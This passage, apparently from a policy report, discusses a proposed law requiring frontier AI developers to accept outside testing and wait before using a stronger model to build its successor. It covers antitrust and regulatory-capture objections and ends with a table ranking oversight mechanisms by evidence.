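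Companies could also avoid embarrassing disputes over changed promises by writing vaguer ones from the start. A company that writes only that it "may consider" a pause can decide against one without revising its framework.

### Amodei's proposal and the charge of capture

In November 2026, Dario Amodei combined several of these mechanisms in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The essay calls for a law requiring the leading developers to assess their risks, accept outside testing and admit evaluators to their offices. The government could block risky training, and a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. Amodei opposes a general pause.

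The waiting period is the newest part. It would give people time to notice a problem while they can still act on it. It would also make it easier to heed a warning, because a developer loses less by waiting when its competitors must wait too. However, it would not bind foreign developers, and it is short. Barrett and colleagues needed three months for one round of comments on a safety case, and Apollo's first assessment at OpenAI lasts four. Ninety days would probably be enough only for evaluators who already worked inside the company and knew its systems.

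Developers can't easily arrange such a wait among themselves. After several of them spoke in September in favour of slowing down, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, alleging that they had agreed to restrict competition. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an exemption from antitrust law. A statute would largely avoid the problem, since the companies would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with each other.

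Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture". The charge has some merit. Anthropic already hosts evaluators and publishes risk reports, so the law would force its competitors to pay for things it does anyway. A newer company might struggle to afford them. Anthropic could also help write the tests, because few people outside the leading developers understand the models well enough.

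The charge applies less well to the waiting period, which would fall first on whichever developer had the strongest model, and competitors could use the time to catch up. That developer would often be Anthropic. The danger of capture depends more on details that the proposal leaves to legislators, such as who pays the evaluators, who chooses them and who can edit their reports. If each company hires its own evaluators, the system will resemble the one in Gujarat, which reported 7% of plants as over the limit when 59% were.

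The table ranks the mechanisms by the strength of the evidence that they change what companies do. The order is a judgement, and most of the evidence comes from industries that understand their hazards better than AI developers understand theirs.

| Rank | Mechanism | Step it mainly repairs | Best evidence | Use in AI so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Auditors assigned and paid independently | Noticing and believing | Randomised experiment on pollution | Audits and embedded trials, but companies choose the auditors |
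| 2 | Outside licensing | Changing the decision | FDA found 1,051 drugs on sale ineffective | Voluntary federal reviews; bills in Congress |
| 3 | Liability and insurance | Changing the decision | Estimated effect on deaths at work | Lawsuits; insurers are seeking exclusions |
| 4 | Whistleblower rewards | Reaching someone with authority | 41% of healthcare frauds against 14% elsewhere | Some protection, no reward for safety warnings |
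| 5 | Incident reports and investigations | Noticing | Decades of use in aviation, no clean comparison | One brief outside investigation of the July intrusion |
| 6 | Safety cases | Believing | Long use in dangerous industries, with serious failures | A few published cases and reviews |
| 7 | A list of every change | Making the change last | Weak; the best-known disclosure study did not hold up | Partial duty in California |
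| 8 | A wait before a model helps build the next | Noticing in time | None yet | Proposed in November 2026 |
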